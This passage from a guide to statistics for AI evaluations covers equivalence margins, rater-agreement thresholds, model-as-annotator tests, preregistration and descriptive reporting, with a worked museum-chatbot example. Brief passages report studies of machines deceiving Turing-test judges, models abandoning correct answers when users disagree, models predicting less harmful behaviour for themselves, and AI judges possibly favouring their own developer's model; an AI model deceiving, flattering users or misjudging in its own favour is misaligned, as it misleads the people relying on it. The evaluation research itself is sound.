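Collecting more answers from each judge can also narrow the interval. The Finnish judges gave 178 verdicts, one after each question. The researchers calculated a ratio for each judge, and the 36 ratios averaged −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.53. The 90% interval is −0.18 to 0.12, which fits inside the stricter margin of 0.2. This is better evidence of near-chance performance than the final decisions are. However, the judges gave these verdicts during the conversation, and 24% were undecided, which pulls the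 ratio towards zero.

Evaluators must also decide whether both ends of the margin matter. If judges mistake the machine for the human significantly more than half the time, the machine fails a test with a two-sided margin because it seems more human than people do. Rahimov and colleagues would probably accept that, since they regard accuracy below 50% as a sign something went wrong in the experiment. An evaluator worried about deception needs only the upper end, because the danger is the same whether judges guess or are systematically fooled. A test with a one-sided margin is called a *non-inferiority test*.

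### Bands for agreement between raters

Many studies also apply a threshold to their raters, to decide whether the scores are consistent enough to use. Raw agreement is a poor basis for this. Suppose two raters each label 90% of answers safe and agree on 85% of them. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

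kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

The usual labels for such values come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The bands are the same whatever the scores are used for. The AI essay judges in Arawjo's example had "substantial" agreement with human raters but still produced a false difference between topics.

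In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) considers it a category error to use these bands as a standard for AI judges. For evaluations of AI agents, he proposes minimum values of *Krippendorff's alpha*, a related measure that handles any number of raters and missing ratings. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores concerning safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company deploys a system.

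Linking the threshold to the consequences improves on the Landis–Koch bands, but the numbers are still mostly conventions. The values of 0.67 and 0.80 follow the content-analysis guidance of Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha. Caban sets a separate threshold of 0.70 for simulated users and admits that he chose it as a round number slightly above 0.67. None of the values comes from a calculation of how often a system would receive the wrong verdict.

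Caban's own survey shows how to respond when agreement is too low. He and three language models independently classified 55 papers on agent evaluation. His headline result was that 80% of the papers misused or omitted measures of agreement, but alpha for that judgement was 0.54, below his minimum for exploratory work. He therefore gives the range across the four raters, 61–84%, and bases his argument on a simpler finding, that 26 of the 55 papers reported no chance-corrected measure. Alpha for that classification was 0.83.

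Segersven and Henttonen took the more common approach. They sorted the Finnish judges' reasoning into five strategies, such as looking for slang or asking about personal memories. Their two sets of codes had a kappa of 0.46, which they describe as "moderate" agreement. They had disagreed on 69 of the 178 cases and settled them by discussion. Readers can judge how reliable the categories are better from that count than from the word "moderate".

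### Agreement that rises with averaging

A study of advice for people with diabetes illustrates another problem with agreement thresholds. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to answer questions about readings from glucose monitors. The assistant answered 144 questions about twelve patient cases, and six senior UK clinicians split the same questions between them, taking two cases each. The clinicians then rated the answers without being told the source. Three of them rated each answer, and nobody rated their own. The assistant's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' averaged 3.58.

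The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It was 0.27 for a single rater, which they called "fair", and 0.53 for the average of three, which they called "moderate". The clinicians did not agree any more closely in the second case. Averaging cancels part of each rater's individual error, and a standard formula predicts the effect. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has

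*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.272 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 0.53. It also gives the number of raters a study would need to reach 0.80.

| Quality | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.22 | 42 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.45 | 15 |
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.59 | 9 |
| Overall | 0.27 | 0.53 | 11 |

Any reliability above zero will exceed any threshold below 1 if the evaluators average enough raters. Evaluators therefore have to specify whether a threshold applies to one rater or to an average, and they should report both reliabilities, as Guo and colleagues do. The reliability of the average is the right figure if later decisions will use scores averaged over the same number of raters. If a single clinician will check each answer in practice, the relevant figure is 0.27 overall and 0.09 for accuracy, the quality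 that matters most for safety.

Even the single-rater reliability of 0.27 comes partly from pooling the assistant's answers with the clinicians'. Reliability was 0.15 within the assistant's answers and 0.05 within the clinicians'. The raters mostly agreed that the assistant's answers were better, but they hardly agreed on which of the clinicians' answers were better.

Low reliability doesn't overturn the main result, because individual errors largely cancel in an average over 864 ratings. But the published interval for the gap, 0.69 to 0.87 points, doesn't account for raters' disagreement about how large the gap is. Also, only six clinicians wrote the human baseline, so the comparison supports only the claim "better than these six clinicians' written answers".

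### Deciding whether a model can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues designed the *alternative annotator test* to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It requires at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

The evaluators set aside one annotator at a time and compare, for each item, how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators. They then calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model counts as beating the annotator if its rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after the evaluators correct for multiple tests.

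The margin represents the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of margin can change the result. In an invented example with 100 items, the model does at least as well as the annotator on 75, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 80. Both counts include 55 ties. The annotator is ahead by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.067. The model wins with the expert margin (p = 0.01) but not with the crowd-worker margin (p = 0.23).

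Results on real data are also sensitive to the margin. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins with four models on ten datasets. With margins below 0.05, all four models failed on every dataset but one, and with margins above 0.3, nearly all of them passed on every dataset. Choosing 0.1 rather than 0.2 can therefore change whether a model passes.

Giving experts the widest margin makes sense for saving money, because their time costs the most. But a model can then pass despite being measurably worse than the annotators, and the margin is widest where expertise matters most. For safety judgements, the harm from a mistake may far outweigh the money saved on an expert's time. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify and include the consequences of mistakes among the possible reasons, so evaluators shouldn't treat 0.2 as a default for expert work.

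Calderon and colleagues use the share of annotators that a model beats to generalise the conclusion "to any annotator", but they calculate each p-value with the items as the sample, so the share describes only the annotators in the study. With three annotators, for example, a model passes by beating two of them.

In the newer test by Omar and colleagues, evaluators repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the model's label, and check how much agreement falls. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, so if alpha among the humans is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and alpha may fall by at most 0.04. This is a non-inferiority test, so a model that raises agreement can pass. Omar and colleagues also offer a two-sided version that fails such a model, for studies in which disagreement between people is of interest.

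Omar and colleagues chose the 10% margin by calculating error rates, which few other proposals do. They simulated thousands of labels with known correct answers and looked for a margin at which models noisier than the human annotators would pass less than 5% of the time. At 10%, models less noisy than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. The simulated models' noise levels differed from the humans' by at least 10 percentage points, so a model only slightly noisier than the humans would probably pass more than 5% of the time.

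The margin grows with human disagreement, so the test becomes too easy to pass when people barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Caban's minimum is much higher, at 0.67, and only 5 of the 19 datasets in Omar and colleagues' main results would meet it. Agreement of 0.2 indicates that the annotators share some signal for a model to match, while 0.67 is a standard for relying on the labels themselves, so a model can pass the replacement test on a task where neither its labels nor the humans' are reliable enough to use.

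## Preregister the threshold and the reporting rules

After choosing a threshold, evaluators can move a result across it by changing the prompt, leaving out an inconvenient conversation or reinterpreting the rule. Preregistration prevents this, but it takes time, and some studies are better off without it.

### When a plan is worth its cost

A plan is worth writing when a decision will depend on the verdict, or when the evaluators could reasonably choose among many prompts or scoring methods. Evaluators of language models nearly always have that choice, since they can try another prompt in minutes.

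*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. The researchers asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably always "a person". Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of the reviews to AI when it read them one at a time, under eight combinations of prompt and settings. When it received ten reviews per prompt, it attributed 11 to 13 of the 100 to AI, depending on the settings. An evaluator could have published either result, and anyone who reran the published prompt would probably have reproduced it.

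Open exploration is better while evaluators are still learning which failures occur and whether raters can use the scale, because a plan written at that stage would probably commit them to the wrong questions. They should label the results exploratory and state how many prompts, scales and scoring methods they tried. Xu and Chen (2026) used this label in *What Does a Harness Repair?* when one question set turned out to be 23 questions smaller than their size rule required, and they published its results without a verdict.

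A study without p-values can also need a preregistered plan, because evaluators can adjust the prompts and raters until assistant X meets the threshold.

### What the plan should fix

A complete plan covers the targets and their versions, the raters, the items, the exclusions, the scoring, the threshold and the reason for it, the verdict labels, the treatment of missing or unclear answers, and what happens after a deviation. Thomas and colleagues offer a template based on the eight-part form from the registration website AsPredicted. For language models, they add the full prompts and settings, a definition of a valid output, and the share of invalid outputs at which evaluators discard a model's results. In their study, they retried each invalid output once, dropped it if the retry also failed, and discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

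Scoring rules that look like technicalities can shift scores by more than the difference under study. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule a program uses to find the final answer in a model's text. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%, although its answers were the same.

The treatment of unreadable answers has a similar effect. Xu and Chen count them as wrong, which gave the model Qwen3-14B a score of 20% on a set of questions about ageing and survival. Only 56% of its answers were readable, so leaving out the rest would have raised the score to 36%. Either rule is defensible, but evaluators who choose after seeing both scores can pick the rule that gives the score they prefer.

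Even a registered threshold can be read in two ways. Singh examined published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to need less memory, is as accurate as the original, and asked whether each evaluation had enough test items to support its claim. Singh had registered a margin of 2 percentage points and added "and at the claim's own margin when it states one".

| Stage | Claims with too few items |
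|---|---|
| Margin of 2 points for every claim | 1 of 12 |
| Each claim's "own margin" | 5 |
| After removing a claim about a measure with no right or wrong answers | 4 |
| Back to 2 points for every claim | 1 of 11 |

The count of four was public for ten days before Singh withdrew it. None of the 16 eligible sources had stated a margin in advance, so the added phrase should not have applied. Singh had instead used the largest difference each source reported, which is a result rather than a tolerance. The plan did not prevent this mistake, but it let Singh and any reader check each count against the original wording. Singh also kept dated amendments that recorded whether anyone had inspected the results before each change.

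A better plan would have defined "a claim's own margin" as a tolerance the source set before its evaluation. Evaluators can find such gaps in a plan's wording by giving two colleagues the draft and some made-up scores, then asking each to work out the verdict alone. If they reach different verdicts, the wording needs more work.

The verdict labels also need definitions, including one for inconclusive results. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether language models use intermediate results they never write down, such as the first sum in a two-step calculation. One test replaces the model's internal trace of the intermediate number with the trace from another problem and checks whether the answer changes to match. The label "used" requires the answer to change at least 10 percentage points more often than after a random replacement, with an interval above zero.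 "Not used" requires the upper end of the interval to be below 2 points. Results in between are "unclear", and a result is "unscorable" if the model fails a minimum accuracy requirement or the test fails on a case with a known answer.

In one model, the answer changed in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% after a random replacement. Shalev Merin therefore left the question unresolved. Having only the labels "use" and "non-use" would have forced a choice between them based on a difference of less than 4 points.

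### A plan for an invented study

Suppose a museum wants a chatbot to play a nineteenth-century lighthouse keeper for its visitors, and has three assistants to choose from. Its staff could register this plan:

| Choice | What the museum registers |
|---|---|
| Decision | The museum will license an assistant only if it meets the threshold. If several do, it will take the cheapest. |
| Targets | Assistants X, Y and Z, with their version numbers, settings and character instructions. All runs take place in the week after registration. |
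| Raters | Four named actors from the museum's costumed tours. A named reserve replaces anyone who withdraws, and scores all sixty transcripts. |
| Items and trials | Twenty scripts for the visitor's side of a conversation. A curator outside the project writes them and releases them after registration. Each assistant goes through each script once. |
| Scoring | Each rater scores every transcript for consistency of character, from 1 ("contradicts the character throughout") to 7 ("never departs from it"). Raters work alone, in random order, without knowing which assistant they are reading. An assistant's score is the average of the four raters' averages. |
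| Exclusions | Staff rerun a conversation once after a technical fault. If the fault recurs, they leave that script out for all three assistants. Refusals and lapses out of character are results, and the raters score them. |
| Missing or unclear ratings | Staff ask once for "one whole number from 1 to 7". If the rater still gives none, the rating stays missing and the report includes the number missing. If a rater has more than three missing, the reserve takes over. |
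| Threshold | 5.0, the average that six professional role-players received from the same four raters in a pilot. |
| "Meets" | The score is at least 5.0, and remains so without any one rater. |
| "Does not meet" | The score is below 5.0, and remains so without any one rater. |
| "Unsettled" | Leaving out one rater changes the verdict. The museum does not license the assistant on this evidence. |
| Statistics | Every rater's average for every assistant. No p-values or intervals, because the museum did not draw its raters at random from any larger group. |
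| Deviations | Staff log each one with the date and the scores they had seen. The verdict stands if the change could not have affected it, or if the original and changed procedures give the same verdict. Otherwise the report gives the averages without a verdict. |

A threshold based on human role-players compares the assistants with the museum's alternative, which is to hire a role-player. The same four raters scored the pilot, so a strict rater lowers both the threshold and the assistants' scores. The museum should report the number of role-players and their qualifications, as STREAM requires for human baselines.

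The leave-one-rater-out check requires little arithmetic. With four raters,

average without a rater = overall average − (rater's average − overall average) / 3

Suppose the raters' averages for one assistant are 6.0, 5.2, 5.0 and 4.4. The overall average is 5.15, which is above the threshold. Without the most generous rater, the average falls to 5.15 − 0.85/3 = 4.87, which is below the threshold, so the verdict is "unsettled". To confirm that an assistant "meets" the threshold, the staff need to leave out only its most generous rater, because leaving out anyone else gives a higher average. An assistant with an overall average of 5.2 passes this check as long as no rater's average is above 5.8.

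Because the check covers only this panel, the plan also fixes the sentence that will report each verdict. A pass is reported as "On these twenty conversations, the four raters gave assistant X an average of [score] for consistency of character, which meets our threshold of 5.0." If the verdict is "unsettled", the sentence names the rater whose removal changes it.

### Asking people a second time

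The museum's rule for unclear ratings matters because a few follow-up questions can reverse the result of a small survey. Suppose an AI developer asks 20 of its researchers whether a new model could do a junior colleague's job, and will add safeguards if at least 5 say yes. If everyone understood the question, 5 would say yes and 15 would say no. But 1 of the 5 and 3 of the 15 misread it and give the opposite answer.

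| Whom the developer asks again | Yes | No | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| Only those who said yes | 4 | 16 | No |
| Everyone | 5 | 15 | Yes |

Of the seven people who said yes in the first count, four meant it and three misread the question. If the developer explains the question only to these seven, the three change their answers and the count falls to four. The person who meant yes but said no gets no chance to correct the mistake.

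The developer had a good reason to follow up, since three of the seven had misunderstood, but it mistakenly checked only the answers that would have triggered the safeguards. A plan can prevent this by requiring the developer to ask either everyone again or nobody, with wording fixed in advance. The plan should also specify which round determines the verdict and require the developer to publish the results of both.

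Some people will answer at length without saying yes or no. Counting them as "no" makes the result look more reassuring than it is, and leaving them out changes the denominator. The developer should report them as a separate group and decide beforehand how they affect the threshold. For example, if a rule requires that nobody says yes, an answer without a clear yes or no should leave the verdict unsettled.

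Readers can check a published survey for the same problem. The counts of yes, no and missing answers should add up to the number of people surveyed, and the authors should explain whom they contacted again and why. A unanimous result after follow-up conversations is weaker evidence than a unanimous first round, particularly if the respondents' managers held those conversations.

### What happens after a deviation

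Few studies go exactly to plan, so evaluators also need to decide how they will handle deviations. Xu and Chen ran four preregistered studies of *harnesses*, the prompts, settings and answer-reading software around a model. In the fourth, they wanted to know whether an automatic search for better prompts produces ones that neglect an answer that is rare in the examples it learns from.

Under that study's rules, a single recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only". Xu and Chen had also promised to register digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before testing them on the first set of held-out questions. They saved the fingerprints as the study ran, but did not register them beforehand. They disclosed this before the held-out tests but did not count it as a deviation.

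After Xu and Chen had seen the results, a review by the AI coding tool Codex concluded that it was one. They accepted this and reran the analysis. None of the 8,426 numbers in the report changed, but they withdrew the verdicts, including those that five of 12 claims had met their criteria. They acknowledge that they adopted the stricter reading knowing the results, although it counted against them.

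Such a strict rule prevents researchers from excusing the deviations that suit them, but it gives a missing fingerprint the same consequence as a changed outcome measure. Before testing on held-out questions in their third study, Xu and Chen changed the conditions under which a prompt search stops, and the main results kept their confirmatory status. But they concede that the original software would have halted some of the searches, so nobody knows which prompts it would have selected. The change could have affected the results more than the missing fingerprints did.

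The museum's rule instead depends on whether the deviation could have changed the verdict. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge this, and the museum's staff could easily decide that their own mistakes were harmless. They should name a person outside the project to judge it, preferably without seeing the scores.

Sometimes the planned test doesn't work. Shalev Merin first tried a test for computed values on a case in which the model certainly computes the value, and the test failed to detect it. Shalev Merin then switched to a test that measured a different quantity, fixed its details, tried it on two new cases with known answers, and applied it to the open question only after it had passed both. If Shalev Merin had applied the first test directly to the open question, its failure would have looked like evidence that the model computes nothing.

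Pilots can blur the boundary between exploration and the registered study. Before their fourth study, Xu and Chen had a rule that no pilot result would change their hypotheses, but they then added a hypothesis because of what the pilot showed. This did little harm because they added it before registration, disclosed the change and kept the pilot's data out of the main study. A paper that mentions a pilot without reporting what changed after it is more concerning.

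### Testing on models or items that nobody has seen

In most sciences, preregistration works because the data do not exist yet. But a released model can answer the questions at any time, so an evaluator could run the whole study and choose the most favourable prompt before registering the plan. Thomas and colleagues propose that evaluators develop their prompts on current models, register the plan with rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released.

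They tested this with 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four developers. In one task, models classified peer reviews. In the other, they read a person's food diary for two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs, so there was no real effect. The researchers counted a false effect if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

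When the researchers ran the same prompt and settings on the next model, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. They also followed their own protocol, registering their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven false effects found with the preceding model disappeared with Grok 4.20. Over the period they studied, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

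These figures do not show that false effects are especially unlikely to carry over. In the published results for the diaries, only 44 of 184 usable scores reached 53%. If one model's results were unrelated to the next model's, about 76% of false effects would disappear, which is close to the observed 73%.

Preregistration protects mainly by allowing only one attempt. Grok 4.20 produced five false effects in its 22 results, four of them under prompts and settings that had not produced one on the preceding model. An evaluator free to search would have found a false effect quickly. Thomas and colleagues make a similar argument in explaining why waiting for a better model is not enough.

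The museum has to choose among three existing assistants, so it cannot wait for the next model. Instead, a curator outside the project keeps the conversations unseen by releasing the scripts only after registration.

Evaluators with many items can set some aside. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 language models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. For eight of the evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar developed their methods on one part of the data, then fixed their main claims, margins and fallbacks before scoring the reserved part once.

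Three outcomes did not replicate as registered. The development data had also suggested that a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, mainly on two evaluations. In the reserved data, the advantage in correlation on those two was −0.11 and +0.03. Without the reserved data, Blandfort and Pawar might have published this pattern as evidence of self-knowledge.

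They also added an analysis after seeing the reserved results, and they call it descriptive because they had not planned it. In this analysis, models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI systems in general, by about 15 percentage points, when given only a description of the situation. That is a sensible way to publish an unexpected result, which readers can then look for in new data. The museum, however, has only twenty conversations, too few to divide, so it relies on a separate pilot.

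### Limits of preregistration

A preregistered threshold can still be too low. Thomas and colleagues set theirs at 53%, which a model that picked at random from each of 100 pairs of diary days would reach about 31% of the time. They chose a low threshold to make small shifts visible, and they note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%. Their threshold suits studies of how results move between models, but an evaluator who used it to claim a real effect would often be wrong.

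The registered comparison can also be a poor one. In their second study, Xu and Chen planned to compare Qwen3-14B's performance with and without prompts found by automatic search. Two of the prompts raised its score on the questions about ageing and survival from 20% to about 54%, but a constant answer would have scored 53.9%, and neither prompt was detectably better. With these prompts, the model answered "yes" to the questions about survival at least 94% of the time. Xu and Chen noticed this because they also calculated the score for a constant answer, and they made that comparison a registered hypothesis in their third study.

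A private time stamp is weak evidence that the plan came first, because evaluators can change the dates on their own files and code commits. A digital fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since the fingerprint was recorded, but it proves the date only if somebody else received it at the time. A registry run by another organisation, such as the Open Science Framework, provides better evidence because it records the date itself.

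Even a public registry cannot show how many other plans an evaluator wrote. If an evaluator privately registers five plans, each with an independent 31% chance of finding a false effect, at least one will find one about 84% of the time, and the evaluator can publish that plan with a genuine time stamp. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a delay. These measures help only if readers look for the other plans.

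Preregistration also doesn't protect against faulty software. Xu and Chen's studies grew out of an earlier project in which a program sent the model the correct answers along with the questions. Repeating the test on new data did not reveal the fault, because the repeat used the same program. The fault was revealed by comparing the length of the intended prompts with the length of those the model received. The museum's staff should therefore read several complete prompts, exactly as the assistants receive them, before registering the plan.

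## Write the descriptive report

The museum's staff have run their sixty conversations and collected the actors' scores. Their registered plan rules out p-values and intervals, so they have to describe the results in enough detail for readers to judge them. The table gives each rater's average over the twenty conversations, on the scale from 1 to 7. The numbers, like the rest of the study, are invented.

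| | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Assistant Z | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
| Rater 2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 | +0.2 |
| Rater 3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| Rater 4 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | +1.1 |
| Average | 5.35 | 4.90 | 4.35 | +0.45 |

### Raw counts and their denominators

The report should first state what happened to every conversation and rating the museum planned. The staff ran 60 conversations, repeated one after a technical fault, and received all 240 ratings. They then counted how often each assistant received each score.

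| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 6 | 14 | 15 | 45 | 80 |
| Assistant Y | 0 | 24 | 36 | 20 | 80 |
| Assistant Z | 12 | 29 | 19 | 20 | 80 |

Assistant X has the highest average, but raters gave it a 1 or 2 six times and never scored Y that low. A museum that fears an embarrassing lapse more than a dull conversation might reasonably prefer Y. The report should mention that the six low ratings all concern the same three conversations, because readers could otherwise think there were six separate lapses.

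*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends reporting the number of independent units separately from the number of observations. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this well in *MICROVERSE*. They placed 25 characters, all played by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert. Each character had a written profile that included its moral boundaries, and could revise a copy of it. Nine runs produced 225 character histories, which Ng and colleagues describe as repeated observations of the same 25 characters, "not 225 independent draws from a population". They decline to draw conclusions about Claude Haiku 4.5 or about language models in general.

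Their counts also help readers interpret the averages. In a second study, they varied how much memory a character needed before it could revise its profile. At settings of 40, 80 and 150, the average time of the first revision was 18.6, 27.0 and 35.0 steps. Only 5, 2 and 1 of the 25 characters revised their profiles at those settings, so the apparent trend is based on few characters, and the last "average" describes only one.

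A percentage can change a lot depending on its denominator. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (Raj, 2026) compared two assistants for university staff who supervise graduate students. One was OpenAI's GPT-5 in a plain chat window, and the other was the smaller GPT-4o-mini inside software that filters its data, checks its output and asks people for approval. Ten raters watched a live demonstration without knowing which system was which, and each gave 30 verdicts.

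| Verdict | Count | Share of all 300 | Share of the 247 that chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with software | 225 | 75% | 91% |
| GPT-5 alone | 22 | 7% | 9% |
| Tie | 31 | 10% | – |
| Can't tell | 22 | 7% | – |

Raj gives the counts and uses the full denominator. Leaving out ties is also legitimate if the report says so. For example, *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) states that experts reviewed 22 cases and that its preference rate covers the 20 on which they expressed a preference.

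Counts can reveal errors too. Raj's raters used a scale from 1 to 5, but GPT-5's average is 0.80 for consistency and 0.90 for following constraints. Both averages are below the scale's minimum, so some of the ten scores behind each must have been zeros, perhaps because of blank answers. A table of how often each score occurred would have shown them. The error probably matters little here, because GPT-5 would still have lost by a wide margin if those zeros had been ones.

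### Every rater's score for every target

The full table shows that rater 3 scored X at 4.4, well below the threshold, which readers can't tell from the average of 5.35. It also shows that rater 3 gave all three assistants their lowest average and rater 4 gave them their highest, so some of the spread comes from differences in how strict the raters are overall.

*ClinicalBench* (2026) shows that a combined score can hide large disagreements between raters. Three raters, including the paper's lead author, judged two methods of answering 50 questions from hospital records. By majority vote, one method led by 24 percentage points. Its lead was 30 points according to one of the two outside raters and 2 points, or one question, according to the other.

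*ClinicalBench* concludes that its result holds without the author's ratings, because the lead is 22 points when an answer counts as correct only if both outside raters accept it. The lead falls to 10 points when acceptance by either rater is enough. A more cautious conclusion would be that both outside raters favoured the same method but disagreed greatly about how much better it was. Readers can reach that conclusion only because the paper reports each rater's result.

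### Ranges and error bars

The raters' averages range from 4.4 to 6.2 for X, 4.6 to 5.1 for Y and 3.7 to 5.0 for Z. A range is easy to understand, but it depends only on the two most extreme raters and tends to widen as more people take part. It also poorly predicts where a new rater's average would fall. If the museum drew a fifth rater from the same population as the other four, that rater's average would fall outside the existing range 40% of the time, because it would have a one in five chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest.

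Many authors would draw a bar chart with error bars instead. For assistant X, the same 80 ratings can produce four very different bars.

| Bar around the average of 5.35 | Length on each side | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, treating 80 ratings as independent | 0.18 | 5.17 | 5.53 |
| Standard error over four raters | 0.38 | 4.97 | 5.73 |
| Standard deviation of the four raters' averages | 0.75 | 4.60 | 6.10 |
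| 95% t interval over four raters | 1.20 | 4.15 | 6.55 |

The standard deviation describes how much these four raters differed. A standard error estimates how much the average would vary if the museum repeated the study with new raters, so it is inferential even when the authors only want to show the spread. The shortest bar also wrongly treats the 80 ratings as independent, though they come from only four people. The second bar is longer, but even if the raters were drawn randomly and their averages followed a bell curve, a bar of one standard error would contain the population's average only 61% of the time.

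Readers often can't tell what error bars represent. In *Reporting in Experimental Philosophy*, 18 of the 58 papers with error bars did not state what the bars represented, and none of the other 40 used standard deviations. Few of the biology students in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* noticed that a chart's error bars were unlabeled, and *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that experts also confuse standard errors with confidence intervals. People who mistake a confidence interval for the spread of individual outcomes overestimate the effects of treatments, according to an experiment by Hofman and colleagues cited in *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022).

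A caption only partly solves the problem. Ng and colleagues shade 95% intervals on one chart and correctly explain in the caption that these are descriptive and do not reflect uncertainty across independent runs, but many readers will see the shading and skip the caption.

With few raters, the best chart shows each rater's scores as individual dots. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* strongly recommends such plots for small samples. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* found that only 13.4% of the papers it surveyed plotted individual points, while 85.6% had at least one bar graph. The museum's chart needs only twelve dots, with a line joining each rater's three scores.

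### Paired differences

The joined dots show how each rater compared the assistants, which separate ranges don't show. All four raters scored X higher than Z, by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The ranges for X and Z still overlap because lenient raters gave Z higher scores than strict raters gave X.

The comparison between X and Y is less clear. Three of the four raters scored X higher, and the average difference is 0.45 points. A 95% t interval over raters would run from about −0.45 to 1.35. The museum's plan excludes this interval, but the four raters' differences also show that X's lead is uncertain, since one is negative and another is only 0.2.

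Reporting "three of four raters" as "75% of raters" can mislead, because the percentage sounds like a survey result. The differences are averages over twenty conversations, so rater 1 may have preferred Y in several of them.

When raters judge the same material, their judgements are not independent. In *mimeo* (2026), a test of AI agents that use instructions compiled from experts' public writing, two AI judges scored the same 112 pairs of outputs. *mimeo* omits a significance test that this dependence would have made invalid. It averages the two ratings for each pair and labels the result descriptive.

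### Leaving out each rater in turn

The museum's plan requires a leave-one-rater-out check for every verdict.

| Rater left out | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Assistant Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5.27 | 4.90 | 4.20 |
| Rater 2 | 5.40 | 4.87 | 4.50 |
| Rater 3 | 5.67 | 5.00 | 4.57 |
| Rater 4 | 5.07 | 4.83 | 4.13 |
| Verdict at 5.0 | Meets | Unsettled | Does not meet |

Assistant Y averages exactly 5.00 without rater 3. The plan defines "meets" as "at least 5.0", so leaving out that rater changes the verdict and the result is unsettled. If the plan had required more than 5.0, Y would not have met the threshold. The staff should apply the rule before rounding, because an average of 4.996 would also appear as 5.00 in the table.

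As in the audiologist study, the check covers only the raters who took part and doesn't show what others would have said.

Authors should repeat the analysis without each rater in turn, not only without the inconvenient one. In Raj's study, rater D gave both systems very low scores, averaging 1.33 and 1.17. Raj rightly keeps D in the main result, but D is the only rater he leaves out when he repeats the analysis. Without D, the two systems' averages change from 4.08 and 1.23 to 4.39 and 1.23. Leaving out a rater who scored the systems almost the same was bound to widen the gap, so this check cannot show whether an enthusiastic rater had inflated it.

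The published averages show that no single rater could have produced the result. A mean gap of 2.85 points across ten raters gives a total of 28.5. Even if one rater had given 5 to one system and 0 to the other on every dimension, the other nine would still have an average gap of (28.5 − 5)/9, or about 2.6 points.

Raj also attributes the raters' low overall agreement to D, but the kappa values do not support this. Kappa for the verdicts averaged 0.16 over the 45 pairs of raters, and the lowest value was −0.11. Even if all nine pairs that include D had that lowest value, the other 36 would average only about 0.23. A more likely reason is that most verdicts favoured the same system, which raises the agreement expected by chance and makes a high kappa harder to reach.

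A leave-one-rater-out check needs at least three raters. As *mimeo* points out, scores from two judges can show that they disagree, but not whether one judge is unusual or the measure is unstable.

Raters with a stake in the result need a separate check. *AlienBench* (2026), which uses language models as judges, removed the judge made by the same company as the model under test and checked whether that model's rank changed. None of the four models tested this way ranked lower afterwards, so there was no sign of favouritism. The paper also set a standard in advance for its ordinary leave-one-out check, requiring agreement among the remaining judges to be at least 0.667 and within 0.1 of the full panel's agreement, which was 0.913.

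Evaluators can also ask how many individual scores would have to change to alter a finding. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calculates how few labels would have to change to erase the direction of a difference. For the museum, Y's average would reach 5.0 if eight of its 80 ratings rose by one point, while X's would fall below 5.0 only if 29 of its ratings dropped by one point. Eight is a small number because raters often differ by a point on this scale.

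### Disagreements, with examples

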